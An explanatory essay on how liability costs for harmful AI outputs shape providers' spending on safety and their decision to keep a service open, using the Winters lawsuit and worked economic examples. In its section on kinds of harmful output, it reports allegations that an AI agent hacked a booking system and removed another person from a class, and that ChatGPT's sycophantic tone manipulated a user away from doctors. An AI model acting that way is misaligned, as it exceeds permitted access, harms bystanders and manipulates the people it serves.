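# How Much Should AI Providers Pay for Harmful Outputs? Liability Costs, Safety Incentives and Continued Service

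## Why a liability cost pulls an AI provider in two directions

Liability law for generative AI determines who pays when a system such as ChatGPT, which writes text or carries out tasks on request, causes someone a loss. A company that offers such a system is a provider, whether or not it trained the underlying model. It may have to compensate victims, pay fines or honour promises to business customers. Economists who study accident law treat these payments mainly as incentives. A provider that expects to pay for bad answers has a reason to make them rarer. It also has a reason to stop answering, which would deprive the public of any answers they find useful.

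### The Winters case

On July 22, 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive Sam Altman in a San Francisco court. Winters had consulted OpenAI's ChatGPT for months about dizziness and unstable blood pressure. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to his complaint, the answers advised him to stay at home, rest in a recliner and see a professional only after eight to ten more episodes. In July 2025 he asked about pain in his groin, and the reply treated it as minor. Hours later he was in intensive care with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage of the lung's arteries by blood clots. One of his physicians attributed the clots partly to his long inactivity. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Winters had delayed treatment by roughly six weeks, and that he says he lost his job, his ministry and eventually his home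 because of the collapse.

These are allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, responded that ChatGPT is not a doctor, that the terms of service make this clear, and that newer versions are better at recognising when a user needs medical attention. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT’s ‘dangerous’ medical advice*, courts have not decided whether such a chatbot is a defective product, a negligent adviser or a tool that its user misused.

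Winters wants money. He also wants the court to order stronger guardrails on health questions, and to halt Health in ChatGPT, a feature that connects the chatbot to a user's medical records, until independent auditors find it safe. OpenAI launched the feature the day after he sued, for free users as well as paying ones, with a warning that ChatGPT can still get medical questions wrong. (The timing is weak evidence about deterrence in either direction, since a company prepares such a launch long before the date.)

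The prospect of paying for harmful outputs affects how much a provider spends on making bad answers rarer and whether it offers the service at all. Winters asks a judge to dictate both decisions, the first through guardrails and the second through a halt. A liability cost leaves them to the provider but changes what each choice costs.

### Harm, award and liability cost

The harm, H, is the loss, in money, that one harmful output causes to users or others: in Winters's case his medical costs, lost earnings and suffering. The award, A, is the sum a provider pays in one successful claim, by court order or settlement. A provider planning ahead needs a third quantity, the liability cost, L, which is what it expects to pay per harmful output:

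L = A × the chance of having to pay it

Suppose a typical award is $1 million and one in fifty harmful outputs leads to a payment. Then L is $20,000, whether the harm was $100,000 or $10 million.

A higher L gives a provider more reason both to invest in mitigation and to exit. Mitigation is anything a provider spends to make harmful outputs rarer or less damaging. For its health feature, OpenAI had hundreds of physicians write realistic scenarios and scoring rubrics to test the models. A provider could also build a filter that detects emergencies. If L is $20,000, a provider saves money on any measure that prevents a harmful output for less than that. The harmful outputs that remain still cost $20,000 each, and their number grows with use. Once a service's expected costs exceed its revenue, the provider does better to exit, which means closing the service or never launching it. A less drastic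 option is partial withdrawal, where the provider keeps the service open but refuses some topics, users, uses or countries.

The two main kinds of harmful output are hallucination and misalignment. A hallucination is a false output presented as fact; PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) gives a made-up citation and a wrong number as examples. Misalignment is a gap between what an AI system does and what its users or developers intend. The cases that matter for liability are chiefly harmful advice or actions that nobody asked for. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed somebody else from the class. This involved no false statement, and the person removed may never have dealt with the provider. Winters alleges both kinds of failure.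 ChatGPT's reassurance about his symptoms was false, and *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*, from his lawyers at Tech Justice Law, also alleges that the chatbot's sycophantic tone played on his faith and drew him away from family and doctors.

Several parties may have contributed to the failure. The developer trained the model and can change how often it fails. The operator is the business or professional who uses the AI in work for others, such as a doctor, a lawyer or an airline. The user asks the question or sets the task. Winters was a user dealing directly with OpenAI, which is both the developer and the provider, so his case has no operator. When a business builds a booking agent on another company's model, the loss could fall on the developer, the operator or the user.

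### Damages, fines and contractual penalties

Courts usually base damages on the harm and award them to the victim, who must first notice the loss, connect it to the output and sue. A regulator can often impose a fine, which goes to the state, without waiting for a victim to come forward, but the fine is for breaching a particular duty. For example, the EU's AI Act lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or to label AI-generated content, according to Axios. A fine for a missing label gives a provider no reason to make its medical answers more accurate.

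Companies can also agree on a sum in advance. Bauer (2026), in *Three Ceilings*, argues that such promises become more important as AI improves. Once a persuasive expert report costs almost nothing to produce, it no longer shows that its author is competent, so a promise to pay if the work turns out wrong has to serve as the evidence instead. Bauer finds three limits on the promise. A reviewer who relies on the same underlying model is likely to miss the same errors. The company can't pay more than it has. And under the penalty doctrine, courts refuse to enforce an agreed sum out of proportion to the interest it protects. In a calibration covering six kinds of professional engagement in four jurisdictions, the exclusions for generative AI that insurers introduced in January 2026 changed which limit applied in eight of the twenty-four combinations, from the legal limit to the company's solvency.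 Agreeing on a sum in advance does little for someone like Winters, who accepted terms that OpenAI wrote, and nothing for a bystander with no contract.

An expected payment of $20,000 gives the provider about the same incentive whoever receives it, but the choice of recipient affects how other people behave. Victims who can collect compensation have a reason to sue, which makes the provider more likely to have to pay. They may also have less reason to be careful. *Liability for Accidents* (2005), a survey of the field by the Harvard economist Steven Shavell, shows that victims who can always recover their full loss have no financial motive to take precautions, which is why many legal rules reduce or deny compensation to careless victims.

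### Origins in the economics of accidents

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the crew of a tug in New York Harbor adjusted the mooring lines of the barge *Anna C*. She broke loose, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with her cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept her afloat, but her attendant had left the previous afternoon and nobody was aboard to see the leak. Was the owner careless in leaving her unattended? Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that the duty to take precautions depends on three things: the probability of an accident, P; the size of the loss; and the burden of adequate precautions, B. Omitting a precaution is careless when

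B < P × H

with H standing for the loss (Hand's own letter was L, which here means the liability cost).

Some invented figures show how this would apply to a chatbot. A filter that sends users with emergency symptoms to a doctor costs one cent per health answer. Without it, one answer in 100,000 causes a $5,000 loss that the filter would have prevented. The expected loss is five cents per answer, so leaving out the filter is careless. If the loss were only $200, the expected loss would be a fifth of a cent, and a reasonable provider could leave it out.

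Hand applied the formula to an injured party, which people who cite it against companies tend to forget. The barge's owner was claiming for damage to its own vessel, and had to bear a third of the loss from the sinking because the attendant was absent. OpenAI's reply to Winters relies on a similar idea, that the user could have gone to a doctor.

Shavell traces the economic analysis of accident law to Guido Calabresi (1970) and Richard Posner (1972). Calabresi's early work used the idea of the "least-cost avoider", the party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. The later theory compares two legal rules. Under strict liability, the responsible party pays for the harm even if it took reasonable care, so a court must establish the harm and its cause but need not judge whether the precautions were adequate. Under negligence, a party pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so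 a provider that tested and guarded its model to the court's standard owes nothing for the errors that remain.

In Shavell's basic model, someone whose activity can hurt others spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. The total cost to society is x + p(x)h. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for both care and harm, and so chooses the x that minimizes the total. Under negligence, the injurer chooses the same x if the court has set it as the standard of care, because spending less would mean paying for the harm too. Both rules therefore produce the right amount of care, a result Shavell credits to Brown (1973).

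Strict liability and negligence differ in how much of an activity takes place under them. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, considers taxi drivers who drive carefully but still occasionally hit pedestrians. Under negligence, the drivers owe nothing for those accidents, so fares don't include the pedestrians' losses and people take too many taxis. Under strict liability, fares rise by the expected losses and demand falls. The trips that disappear are the ones worth less to passengers than their full cost, including the harm to pedestrians. So when liability shrinks a service, it is too heavy only if the lost part did more good than harm.

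Shavell also explains why competition alone may not make sellers careful enough. If diners knew each restaurant's risk of food poisoning, they would avoid dirty kitchens even without liability. But if they know only the average risk, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it, so hygiene stays poor everywhere. Someone asking a chatbot about groin pain is much more like the second kind of diner. They may well know that chatbots make mistakes, but have little idea how often this one makes them on this subject.

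### Why generative AI is a hard case

A general-purpose model's harms are harder to predict than a taxi firm's accidents, because the model answers questions about nearly everything and both P and H differ enormously from one question to the next. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* describes a man diagnosed with bromide poisoning after he had sought diet advice from ChatGPT and replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed the schedule by which she reduced the medication keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A precaution that is clearly worth its burden for the epilepsy question would be a nuisance to someone using the same service to rewrite a cover letter, and the provider has to tell the two apart automatically, often from a few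 words.

Errors also persist after every sensible precaution, so a provider under strict liability never stops paying. Under negligence it can stop, but only if it knows what standard a court will apply. Sarel's 2023 law and economics article, *Restraining ChatGPT*, raised the more hopeful possibility that models would improve fast enough on their own to leave no market failure to correct. Models have improved a great deal since, but people now rely on them for many more questions, and weightier ones, so a lower error rate need not mean less harm.

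Taxi fares can rise to cover accidents, but many people use chatbots for free. OpenAI's health feature gives free users GPT-5.5 Instant and paying users GPT-5.6 Sol, which the company calls its strongest model for health questions. A free user's injury can be just as costly as a subscriber's, but the free user brings in less revenue to cover it. In Shavell's model, strict liability leads to the right amount of activity because the injurer who pays for all the harm also weighs all the benefit, either directly or through the price customers pay. But the provider of a free chatbot collects only a fraction of the benefit. If it has to pay for all the harm, it may drop answers that do more good than harm overall.

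### The argument in premises

The case for aiming at a middle level of liability can be set out in five premises.

Premise 1: A higher liability cost leads providers to spend more on mitigation.

Premise 2: That mitigation makes harmful outputs rarer or less damaging.

Premise 3: Beyond some level, the liability cost leads providers to exit.

Premise 4: Exit deprives people of something of value.

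Premise 5: A regulator or court can find a level high enough to produce the mitigation and low enough to avoid the exit.

If all five assumptions hold, the law should aim for that level, but none is obviously true. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents an economic model that casts doubt on the link between liability and mitigation. In one variant, making the provider of an AI model liable for accidents at the firms that build on it leaves everyone's safety investment and profits unchanged, because the provider passes the cost on to those firms through higher access fees. The result is limited, since the firms already carry safety-related costs in the baseline and the provider needs paying customers to pass the liability on. Still, it suggests that the company held liable may not be the one that bears the cost.

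Whether mitigation works depends partly on the technology. OpenAI has retired the model Winters used. In response to a lawsuit over a fatal overdose, the company also said it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's handling of sensitive situations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. This doesn't show how much of the change came from fear of lawsuits and how much from ordinary competition to build better models.

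The two sides mostly don't address each other's arguments about how much would be lost if providers left the market. Pusateri warned that blaming chatbots for people's medical outcomes "risks getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools", in a statement carried by The News International's *OpenAI sued after ChatGPT's health advice led to medical emergency, lawsuit claims* (2026). A defendant has an interest in making this argument, but its merit doesn't depend on who makes it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault, accepts that heavier liability may slow deployment and considers it justified anyway. It recommends joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect the whole sum from any one of the careless parties, because this would push AI companies to invest in preventing harm and insuring against it. The jurors'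 verdicts are evidence about how people assign blame, but they can't establish how much would be lost through slower deployment.

A court or regulator then has to find the right level of liability. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current American law, judges who regard AI as useful to society will probably not hold its makers strictly liable. Claimants would then have to prove negligence while norms of reasonable practice are still forming. A judge in such a case sees one person harmed by an answer, but has no comparable evidence about the people who got to hospital in time because of similar answers.

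## The lowest useful and the highest bearable liability cost

To set liability at the right level, a court or regulator has to know the liability cost at which a provider starts to mitigate harm and the cost at which it stops offering the service. Shavell's model of care gives both if the provider can pay only from a limited margin. The version below uses invented figures for illustration.

### The provider's calculation

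For each batch of 1,000 answers, the provider earns a margin m, which is revenue minus running costs, before any spending on safety or compensation. Without mitigation, p₀ of the answers are harmful errors. Each time the provider spends c on mitigation, the number of errors falls by a factor of e, about 2.7. Two errors would fall to 0.74 after the first c and to 0.27 after the second.

A provider that buys x of these reductions spends c·x and still makes p₀·exp(−x) errors, each of which costs it L. Its total bill is

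c·x + p₀·exp(−x)·L

and it chooses the x that makes this bill smallest. A little more mitigation saves money as long as the remaining errors, multiplied by L, come to more than c. The provider stops when the two are equal, which leaves

remaining errors = c / L

Doubling the liability cost therefore halves the errors. But if p₀·L is below c to begin with, even the first step of mitigation costs more than it saves, and the provider does nothing. The lowest useful liability cost is

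L = c / p₀

Below that level liability moves money from the provider to victims without making the service any safer.

The upper limit depends on the whole bill. Getting down to c/L errors takes ln(p₀·L/c) reductions, at a cost of c each. The errors that remain then cost L apiece, and c/L errors at L apiece come to c, however high L is. A provider whose liability cost rises tenfold thus pays its victims the same total as before, since it makes a tenth of the errors. The entire increase in its bill is mitigation spending. Its profit is

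m − c − c·ln(p₀·L/c)

which reaches zero at the highest bearable liability cost:

L = (c / p₀)·exp(m/c − 1)

Above this limit the provider exits, assuming that it can't refuse the riskiest questions. The upper limit is exp(m/c − 1) times the lower one, so the relative width of the range depends only on the margin m relative to the mitigation cost c. If m is no bigger than c, there is no range, and the provider exits before L is high enough to make it start mitigating.

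### A worked example

Imagine a travel assistant that makes two harmful errors and earns $4.50 per 1,000 answers. A typical error sends someone to the station on the wrong day with a $30 ticket that the railway won't refund, so H is $30. Each reduction in errors by a factor of e costs $1. Before counting the harm, users get $6 more in benefit than they pay per 1,000 answers.

The lowest useful liability cost, L, is $0.50, and the highest bearable L is about $16.56. Neither formula includes the harm, H, so H can fall outside this range, and here it is well above it.

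In the table, the total benefit is the users' $6 plus the provider's $4.50, minus the costs of mitigation and harm. Compensation doesn't change the total, because the victims receive what the provider pays. Shavell used the same kind of measure in 1980, weighing the benefits people get from an activity against its losses.

| Liability cost per error, L | Remaining errors | Mitigation spending | Provider's profit | Total benefit |
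|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 | $0 | $4.50 | −$49.50 |
| $0.50 | 2 | $0 | $3.50 | −$49.50 |
| $5 | 0.2 | $2.30 | $1.20 | $2.20 |
| $10 | 0.1 | $3.00 | $0.50 | $4.50 |
| $16.56 | 0.06 | $3.50 | $0 | $5.19 |
| $30, provider exits | none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $30, if it stayed | 0.03 | $4.09 | −$0.59 | $5.41 |

*All figures are per 1,000 answers except L.*

The service is most profitable, and does the most damage, when the provider faces no liability. Two errors then cost users $60, against $10.50 of value to everyone. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), which models an economy where AI agents do much of the work, has the same result: as the liability that firms actually face approaches zero, their spending on checking the agents' work falls to the minimum feasible level. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) adds that a firm may deploy more AI than is good for society when outsiders bear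 part of the loss from its security breaches. A regulator who can't make the firm improve its security may have to limit deployment, which that paper treats as a second-best measure.

Liability starts to have an effect at the lower limit of $0.50, but this travel assistant still does more harm than good until L reaches about $3.51. If a court set L at $2, the provider would spend money on safety, but the public would still be better off if the service closed.

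The gains level off at higher liability costs. Raising the cost from $10 to $16.56 adds only 69 cents of total benefit, while setting it slightly too high makes the provider leave and eliminates the entire benefit. A regulator who doesn't know the provider's exact margin should therefore choose a cost near the maximum instead of $10 only if at least 87% sure that the provider will stay.

### When exit is the right result

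Suppose the law makes the provider pay for the full harm, so that L is $30. The provider must then spend at least $5.09 per 1,000 answers, with $4.09 going to mitigation and $1 to compensation for the remaining errors. It earns $4.50, so it closes. As with the taxi trips that disappear under strict liability, this is good only if the service was worth less than its full cost. The travel assistant provided $10.50 of benefit, so the public loses $5.41 per 1,000 answers when it closes. The provider closes anyway because it collects only $4.50 of that benefit.

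Now suppose users could get nearly the same information from a railway timetable, so that their benefit beyond the price is 40 cents. The service is then worth $4.90 to everyone combined but costs $5.09, a net loss of 19 cents, so closing it is right.

In both cases, the provider earns $4.50, faces costs of $5.09 and shuts down. Even if a company sincerely warns that liability will force it to close a service, a judge cannot tell from the warning whether the closure would be a loss, because that depends on a benefit that does not appear in the company's accounts.

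This is a difficulty for the legal scholar Gabriel Weil, one of the main advocates of strict liability for AI. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) writes that strict liability, properly applied, would discourage innovation only when the risks exceed the expected benefits. That holds if the developer collects the benefits. Weil accepts that AI may also benefit people who don't pay for it, but would deal with this through subsidies. In a companion post, *The limits of liability*, Weil (2024) argues that developers and their customers capture most of the benefits of better AI while third parties bear most of the risk. But the developer decides whether to close, and its customers' gains affect that decision only as far as it can charge for them.

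Some benefits reach people who are neither. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) observes that companies can be expected to do too little about harms to non-customers and also to supply too few benefits to them, since neither changes what the company earns. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), makes such uncollected benefits one of the reasons for preferring negligence to strict liability. (If the travel assistant owed nothing once it had spent the right $4.09 on mitigation, it would stay open with a profit of 41 cents.)

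### Passing the cost into prices

At full liability, the travel assistant loses 59 cents per 1,000 answers. If its provider raised the price by 60 cents per 1,000 answers and users stayed, it would just break even. The users' benefit would fall from $6 to $5.40, and the total would be the full $5.41. Most users would hardly notice an increase of 0.06 cents per answer.

Such a price rise has the same effect as the higher fares in Shavell's taxi example. It also corrects for buyers' mistakes about risk, as Polinsky and Shavell (2010) show with a widget that costs $10 to make and causes $1 of harm on average. Without liability the price is $10, and a buyer who values the widget at $10.85 but thinks the average harm is only 75 cents buys it and ends up 15 cents worse off on average. Liability raises the price to $11, so the same buyer doesn't buy it. Insurance can distort the choice too. A traveler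 whose policy refunds wasted tickets has little reason to care how often the assistant gets the day wrong, unless the assistant's price includes the cost of its errors.

The same reasoning applies to users who leave when the assistant becomes more expensive. After the increase, the provider's margin is $5.10, almost exactly the cost of mitigation and harm, so the users who leave are those who valued the answers at less than the cost of supplying them safely. Cato Institute's *Does Product Liability Make Us Safer* (2012) describes the buyer in a competitive market as purchasing, in effect, a liability insurance policy bundled with the product. That is a good purchase only if the buyer values the added safety more than the added cost.

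The provider of a free chatbot cannot recover liability costs by raising its price. It can show more advertising or charge subscribers more, but subscribers then also pay for errors in other people's use, and some will leave even though the service is worth what their own use costs. The margin on a free user may also be smaller than c, in which case the provider will withdraw before any liability cost leads it to mitigate.

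Competition is not an obstacle when every seller faces the same law, because their prices all rise together, but it becomes one when the law can't reach some rivals. A foreign provider may have no assets that a court can seize, and anyone can download an open-weight model for free and run it without a provider. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* treats both rival providers and open-weight models as alternatives that reduce the fee a provider can charge. For the travel assistant, every dollar taken off the margin divides the highest bearable L by about 2.7, so a rival who forces the margin down from $4.50 to $3.50 lowers the limit from $16.56 to about $6.09.

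Rivals that liability can't reach also make exit worse than the table shows. The benefit in the exit row is zero only if users go without an assistant or turn to something harmless. If they move to a similar assistant whose provider neither pays for harm nor mitigates it, they again suffer two errors per 1,000 answers, and the total benefit is close to −$49.50. Weil concedes that liability alone doesn't solve this problem. A treaty under which countries, particularly the United States and China, enforced each other's judgments would help, but Weil doubts that it is feasible.

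Such rivals are more dangerous when buyers can't see quality. A user comparing two travel assistants can see that one costs 60 cents more, but not that it makes a sixtieth as many errors and compensates users for the ones it does make. Shavell notes the same weakness in voluntary warranties, because people who underestimate a risk think a full warranty is overpriced and choose a cheaper product with less protection. Polinsky and Shavell expect the public to know the risks of most widely sold products fairly well, since journalists and regulators have good reason to look for them, but they make an exception for harms that are small or infrequent, hard to trace, or slow to appear. The travel assistant's errors would fit this exception fairly well, because thousands of people would each lose a $30 ticket and most would blame themselves or the railway.

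### A lower liability cost, a subsidy or full liability

If a worthwhile service would close at an L of $30, one way to keep it open is to reduce L to just under $16.56. The total benefit is then $5.19, and the public loses 22 cents compared with the best outcome. Victims bear a larger loss of 81 cents, since they suffer $1.81 of harm per 1,000 answers and recover $1.

The total falls so little because small departures from full liability barely affect it. It is less than two cents lower at an L of $25 than at $30. Shavell uses this property to argue for reduced damages on different grounds. If injurers are uninsured and dislike risk, the best level of damages under strict liability is below the harm, because a small reduction relieves them of risk while barely reducing the care they take.

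Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, uses history to argue for limited liability. It observes that innovative American technologies very often have limited exposure to lawsuits, and lists waivers for the COVID vaccine, SpaceX's rocket launches and cell phone towers. All of these technologies went ahead, and we can't tell from the list which would have done so without a waiver. A complete waiver would also leave the provider doing nothing about its errors, as in the table's first row, unless a regulator or its customers made it act.

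With a subsidy, L stays at $30 and the government pays the provider 60 cents per 1,000 answers to stay. Victims recover everything and the total is again $5.41, less the damage the extra taxes do to the rest of the economy. On these numbers, the subsidy is better than the lower L as long as raising a dollar of tax does less than about 36 cents of such damage. Weil prefers subsidies because a government can aim them at the kinds of AI development that benefit outsiders, whereas lower liability helps every developer in proportion to the harm it causes. This is a strong argument, because a reduction in L helps the most careless provider most and does nothing for a provider that makes no errors.

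The state could instead pay part of the mitigation cost. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that this would raise both safety spending and profits, at public expense. For the travel assistant, a 14% contribution would be enough. It would cost the state 61 cents, slightly more than the simple payment, and produce a slightly smaller total of $5.39, because a provider that gets mitigation at a discount buys a little too much.

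Full liability with higher prices needs no public money and compensates victims in full. To set a reduced L or a subsidy, the authorities would have to estimate the provider's margin and mitigation costs, which would be very hard because the best source for both figures is the provider, and it benefits from appearing less profitable than it is. A provider that is free to change its prices can find out directly whether users will pay. Higher prices are therefore the best of the three remedies where the provider can charge users and its rivals face the same rule. Where most of the benefit goes to people who will never be customers, the provider can't recover the value of that benefit through prices, and a subsidy makes more sense. A lower L suits a government that can't apply the rule to rivals and won't fund a subsidy, but that government should acknowledge that victims are financing the service.

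### How much depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption is that mitigation never gets harder. In the example, each halving of errors costs 69 cents, whether it is the first or the tenth. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* instead assumes, based on research into how models improve with more data, that errors fall in proportion to a power of the amount of safety training. If that power is one half, each halving takes four times as much training as the last.

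Suppose the travel assistant faces this curve. Repeating its original safety training costs 50 cents per 1,000 answers, so mitigation still begins at an L of $0.50. The provider now exits at an L of about $3.04 instead of $16.56, when it is still making 1.1 errors per 1,000 answers. At a harm of $30, even the best amount of training leaves a combined cost of $22.49, more than twice what the service is worth to everyone, so exit at full liability is now the right result. The margin, the starting errors and the harm are unchanged, so judging whether an exit is wasteful depends heavily on a cost curve that outsiders can rarely observe.

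Some errors may be impossible to remove, however much the provider spends. If 0.1 errors per 1,000 answers can't be prevented, the upper limit in the original example falls from $16.56 to about $7.91, because the provider still has to pay for those errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that such costs can reduce safety even when every provider stays in business. New liability directly raises a provider's investment in safety, but indirectly lowers it by making the business less profitable. The indirect effect can outweigh the direct one when training can do little to reduce accidents.

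The example counts mitigation as a cost of each batch of answers. This fits human review, but a provider pays for training once and then uses it in every answer. A provider that produces ten times as many answers pays a tenth as much per batch for the same training. A liability cost that a large provider can easily bear may therefore force a small one with the same error rate to close.

Real services also make many kinds of error. Suppose one of the travel assistant's two errors costs $5 and the other $55, which still averages $30, and that the provider can work on each separately at 50 cents per reduction. If it pays $30 for either kind, it works equally hard on both. If it pays for the actual harm each time, it prevents more of the $55 errors and fewer of the $5 ones, and its total cost falls from $5.09 to $4.50, which is almost exactly its margin. In this case, more accurate damages would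 help keep the service open nearly as much as the 60-cent price rise.

A court may not know H either. If the provider's margin were $6, it could bear an L of up to about $74, and full liability at $30 would leave it in business. But if a court mistakenly put the harm at $90, the provider would close. Liability is probably too low more often than too high, since many victims never claim and some companies couldn't pay. Shavell also cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar that victims receive. If the provider spends 50 cents on lawyers for each dollar of compensation, its $16.56 limit leaves only $11.04 for the victim. Shavell concludes that where lawsuits are worth having, the injurer should pay the full costs of litigation as well as the harm, because an accident that leads to a suit causes both. Including those costs raises the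 ideal L without raising the provider's limit.

Competition could remove the useful range altogether. When rivals force the price down, users gain what the provider loses, so the travel assistant is still worth $10.50 to everyone before mitigation and harm. But if the provider's margin falls below about $2.95, it withdraws the assistant at an L below $3.51, the level at which the assistant starts to do more good than harm. No liability cost then gives an acceptable result without a subsidy or a general rise in prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that competition is less damaging than this among firms that build on a model. It generally leads them to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's profit, although thinner profits can still reduce total safety investment.

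### What changes as models improve

Cheaper mitigation widens the range at both ends. If c falls from $1 to 86 cents, the travel assistant's provider can barely bear the full $30. If c falls to 50 cents, the range runs from $0.25 to about $745, and the provider makes a profit of $1.61 at a liability cost of $30.

If a new model makes one error per 1,000 answers instead of two, before any special effort, both limits double, to $1.00 and about $33.12. The provider can now bear full liability, but an L of 75 cents, which used to lead it to do some mitigation, no longer does. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* likewise finds that firms have less reason to spend on checking when their agents are better aligned from the start.

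If a legislature had fixed L at $10 when mitigation cost $1, the travel assistant would have stayed open, at a modest sacrifice. Once mitigation cost 50 cents, the assistant would no longer need L to be that low to stay open, since the provider could easily pay $30. Keeping L at $10 would then leave three times as many errors as full liability and cost the public 45 cents per 1,000 answers.

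## How large damages must be when many harms go unpaid

At an L of $30, the travel assistant's provider pays for the whole harm of every error. In practice, few victims would sue over a $30 ticket, even if they knew that the chatbot was to blame. If only a share s of harms leads to payment, L is A × s, and the provider faces the full harm only if

A = H / s

If one lost ticket in ten leads to payment, the award has to be $300. An award of $30 would make L only $3, which is too low for the assistant to do more good than harm.

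### The multiplier and punitive damages

In *Deterrence and Damages*, Craswell (1999) calls this rule the multiplier principle and traces it from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 article on crime and punishment back to Jeremy Bentham and Cesare Beccaria. In Craswell's example, a firm runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak that would cost $6 million, and could change its operations so that the leak would cost only $5 million. The change is worth $10,000 to society. But if the firm has only a one-in-four chance of having to pay for a leak, the change reduces its expected damages by just $2,500, so it won't spend more than that. Multiplying the damages by four raises the firm's expected saving to $10,000.

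In the United States the extra money could come from punitive damages, which a court adds to the victim's compensation. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that deterrence ordinarily calls for them only when the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability. They also warn that punitive damages against a corporation often punish its shareholders and customers instead of the employees at fault. This objection is serious when the goal is punishment but weaker when it is deterrence, because the cost of errors has to reach users through prices anyway.

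American law allows punitive damages only for reprehensible conduct. Calandrillo (2012) finds no economic basis for this requirement, since a company that escapes liability by luck is under-deterred just like one that escapes it by concealment. Under current law, a travel assistant's wrong answer about a day does not count as reprehensible conduct, so its provider would almost never owe the other $270.

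The US Supreme Court has also limited the size of punitive awards. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996) it struck one down as unconstitutional and told lower courts to consider, among other things, how reprehensible the conduct was and how far the award exceeded the harm. In 2003 it added that few awards far above a single-digit multiple of the compensation would survive. An extra $270 on top of $30 in compensation is a multiple of nine, barely within that range. If only one error in fifty led to payment, the extra sum would have to be forty-nine times the compensation.

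### Estimating the share of harms that go unpaid

Even a court that could award any sum would need to know s, and nobody counts the travelers who threw away a ticket without complaining. If the court assumes that one in ten victims is paid, it awards $300, but if the true figure is one in five, L is $60. The travel assistant then closes even if its provider has raised the price by the 60 cents that made full liability affordable. The award can also change s, because more people will sue for $300 than for $30, so a multiplier based on past claims tends to be too high. Making claims easier can avoid these problems. If a class action paid half of the victims, an award of $60 each would be enough, and nobody would have to show that the provider was reprehensible.

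Craswell's main objection is that the multiplier is seldom necessary. It depends on a defendant's chance of paying staying the same however the defendant behaves, but courts are usually more likely to punish serious violations than marginal ones. Suppose they punish a quarter of the $6 million leaks but only a fifth of the $5 million ones. The firm then saves $5,000 by changing its operations, so doubling the damages is enough. If they punish only a tenth of the smaller leaks, ordinary compensation gives the firm the right incentive. Something similar could happen with chatbots if juries are more willing to blame a provider for an obvious error than for an obscure one.

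The drawback is that the firm's total bill no longer matches the harm it does. With ordinary compensation and a one-in-ten chance of paying, the reformed firm expects to pay $5,000 for leaks that cost other people $50,000 on average. It has enough reason to be careful but too little reason to limit its activity. But this is an advantage if full liability would close a worthwhile service, because the provider has a strong reason to mitigate harm at a cost it can bear.

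Juries make the sums even less predictable because they set punitive awards largely by intuition. Differences between verdicts can average out for a large provider with thousands of claims, but a small provider may go out of business if its first trial ends in an unusually large award.

### The insolvency limit

No multiplier can make a company pay more than it has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of an injurer with $30,000, who treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. Raising damages above what a company can pay therefore gives it no further incentive to prevent harm.

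A developer worth $800 billion whose model caused $5 trillion of harm could pay for at most 16% of it, and probably less, since its shares would collapse after such a disaster. It would also have no financial reason to reduce the harm from $5 trillion to $1 trillion, because it would lose everything either way.

Shavell shows that the problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a company that takes proper care is not liable. Suppose the disaster has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening each year and a precaution would halve it. The precaution is worth $2.5 billion a year to society. Under strict liability, it saves the developer $400 million a year, half of an expected loss of $800 million. Under negligence, if courts require the precaution, taking it saves the whole $800 million. If the precaution cost $600 million a year, a developer would therefore take it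 under negligence but not under strict liability. At $1 billion a year, the developer would not take it under either rule.

How close AI companies are to this limit depends on the size of the disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considers a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Based on figures mostly from 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could have paid it, and many smaller AI companies could not. OpenAI and Anthropic could have paid only if investors were willing to put in more money. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, concludes that insolvency is not the industry's most important distortion, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. The insolvency limit matters a great deal for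 harms in the trillions of dollars, but hardly matters for a $30 ticket unless the provider is very small.

### Punitive damages for near misses

An essay in Noema describes an AI system that kills a million people, which would bankrupt the company and exhaust any plausible insurance policy. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* therefore proposes a form of punitive damages that would "pull forward" the expected cost, so that the company pays before a disaster happens. Courts would impose these damages in near-miss cases, where an accident was small enough to compensate but came from the same source as a possible catastrophe.

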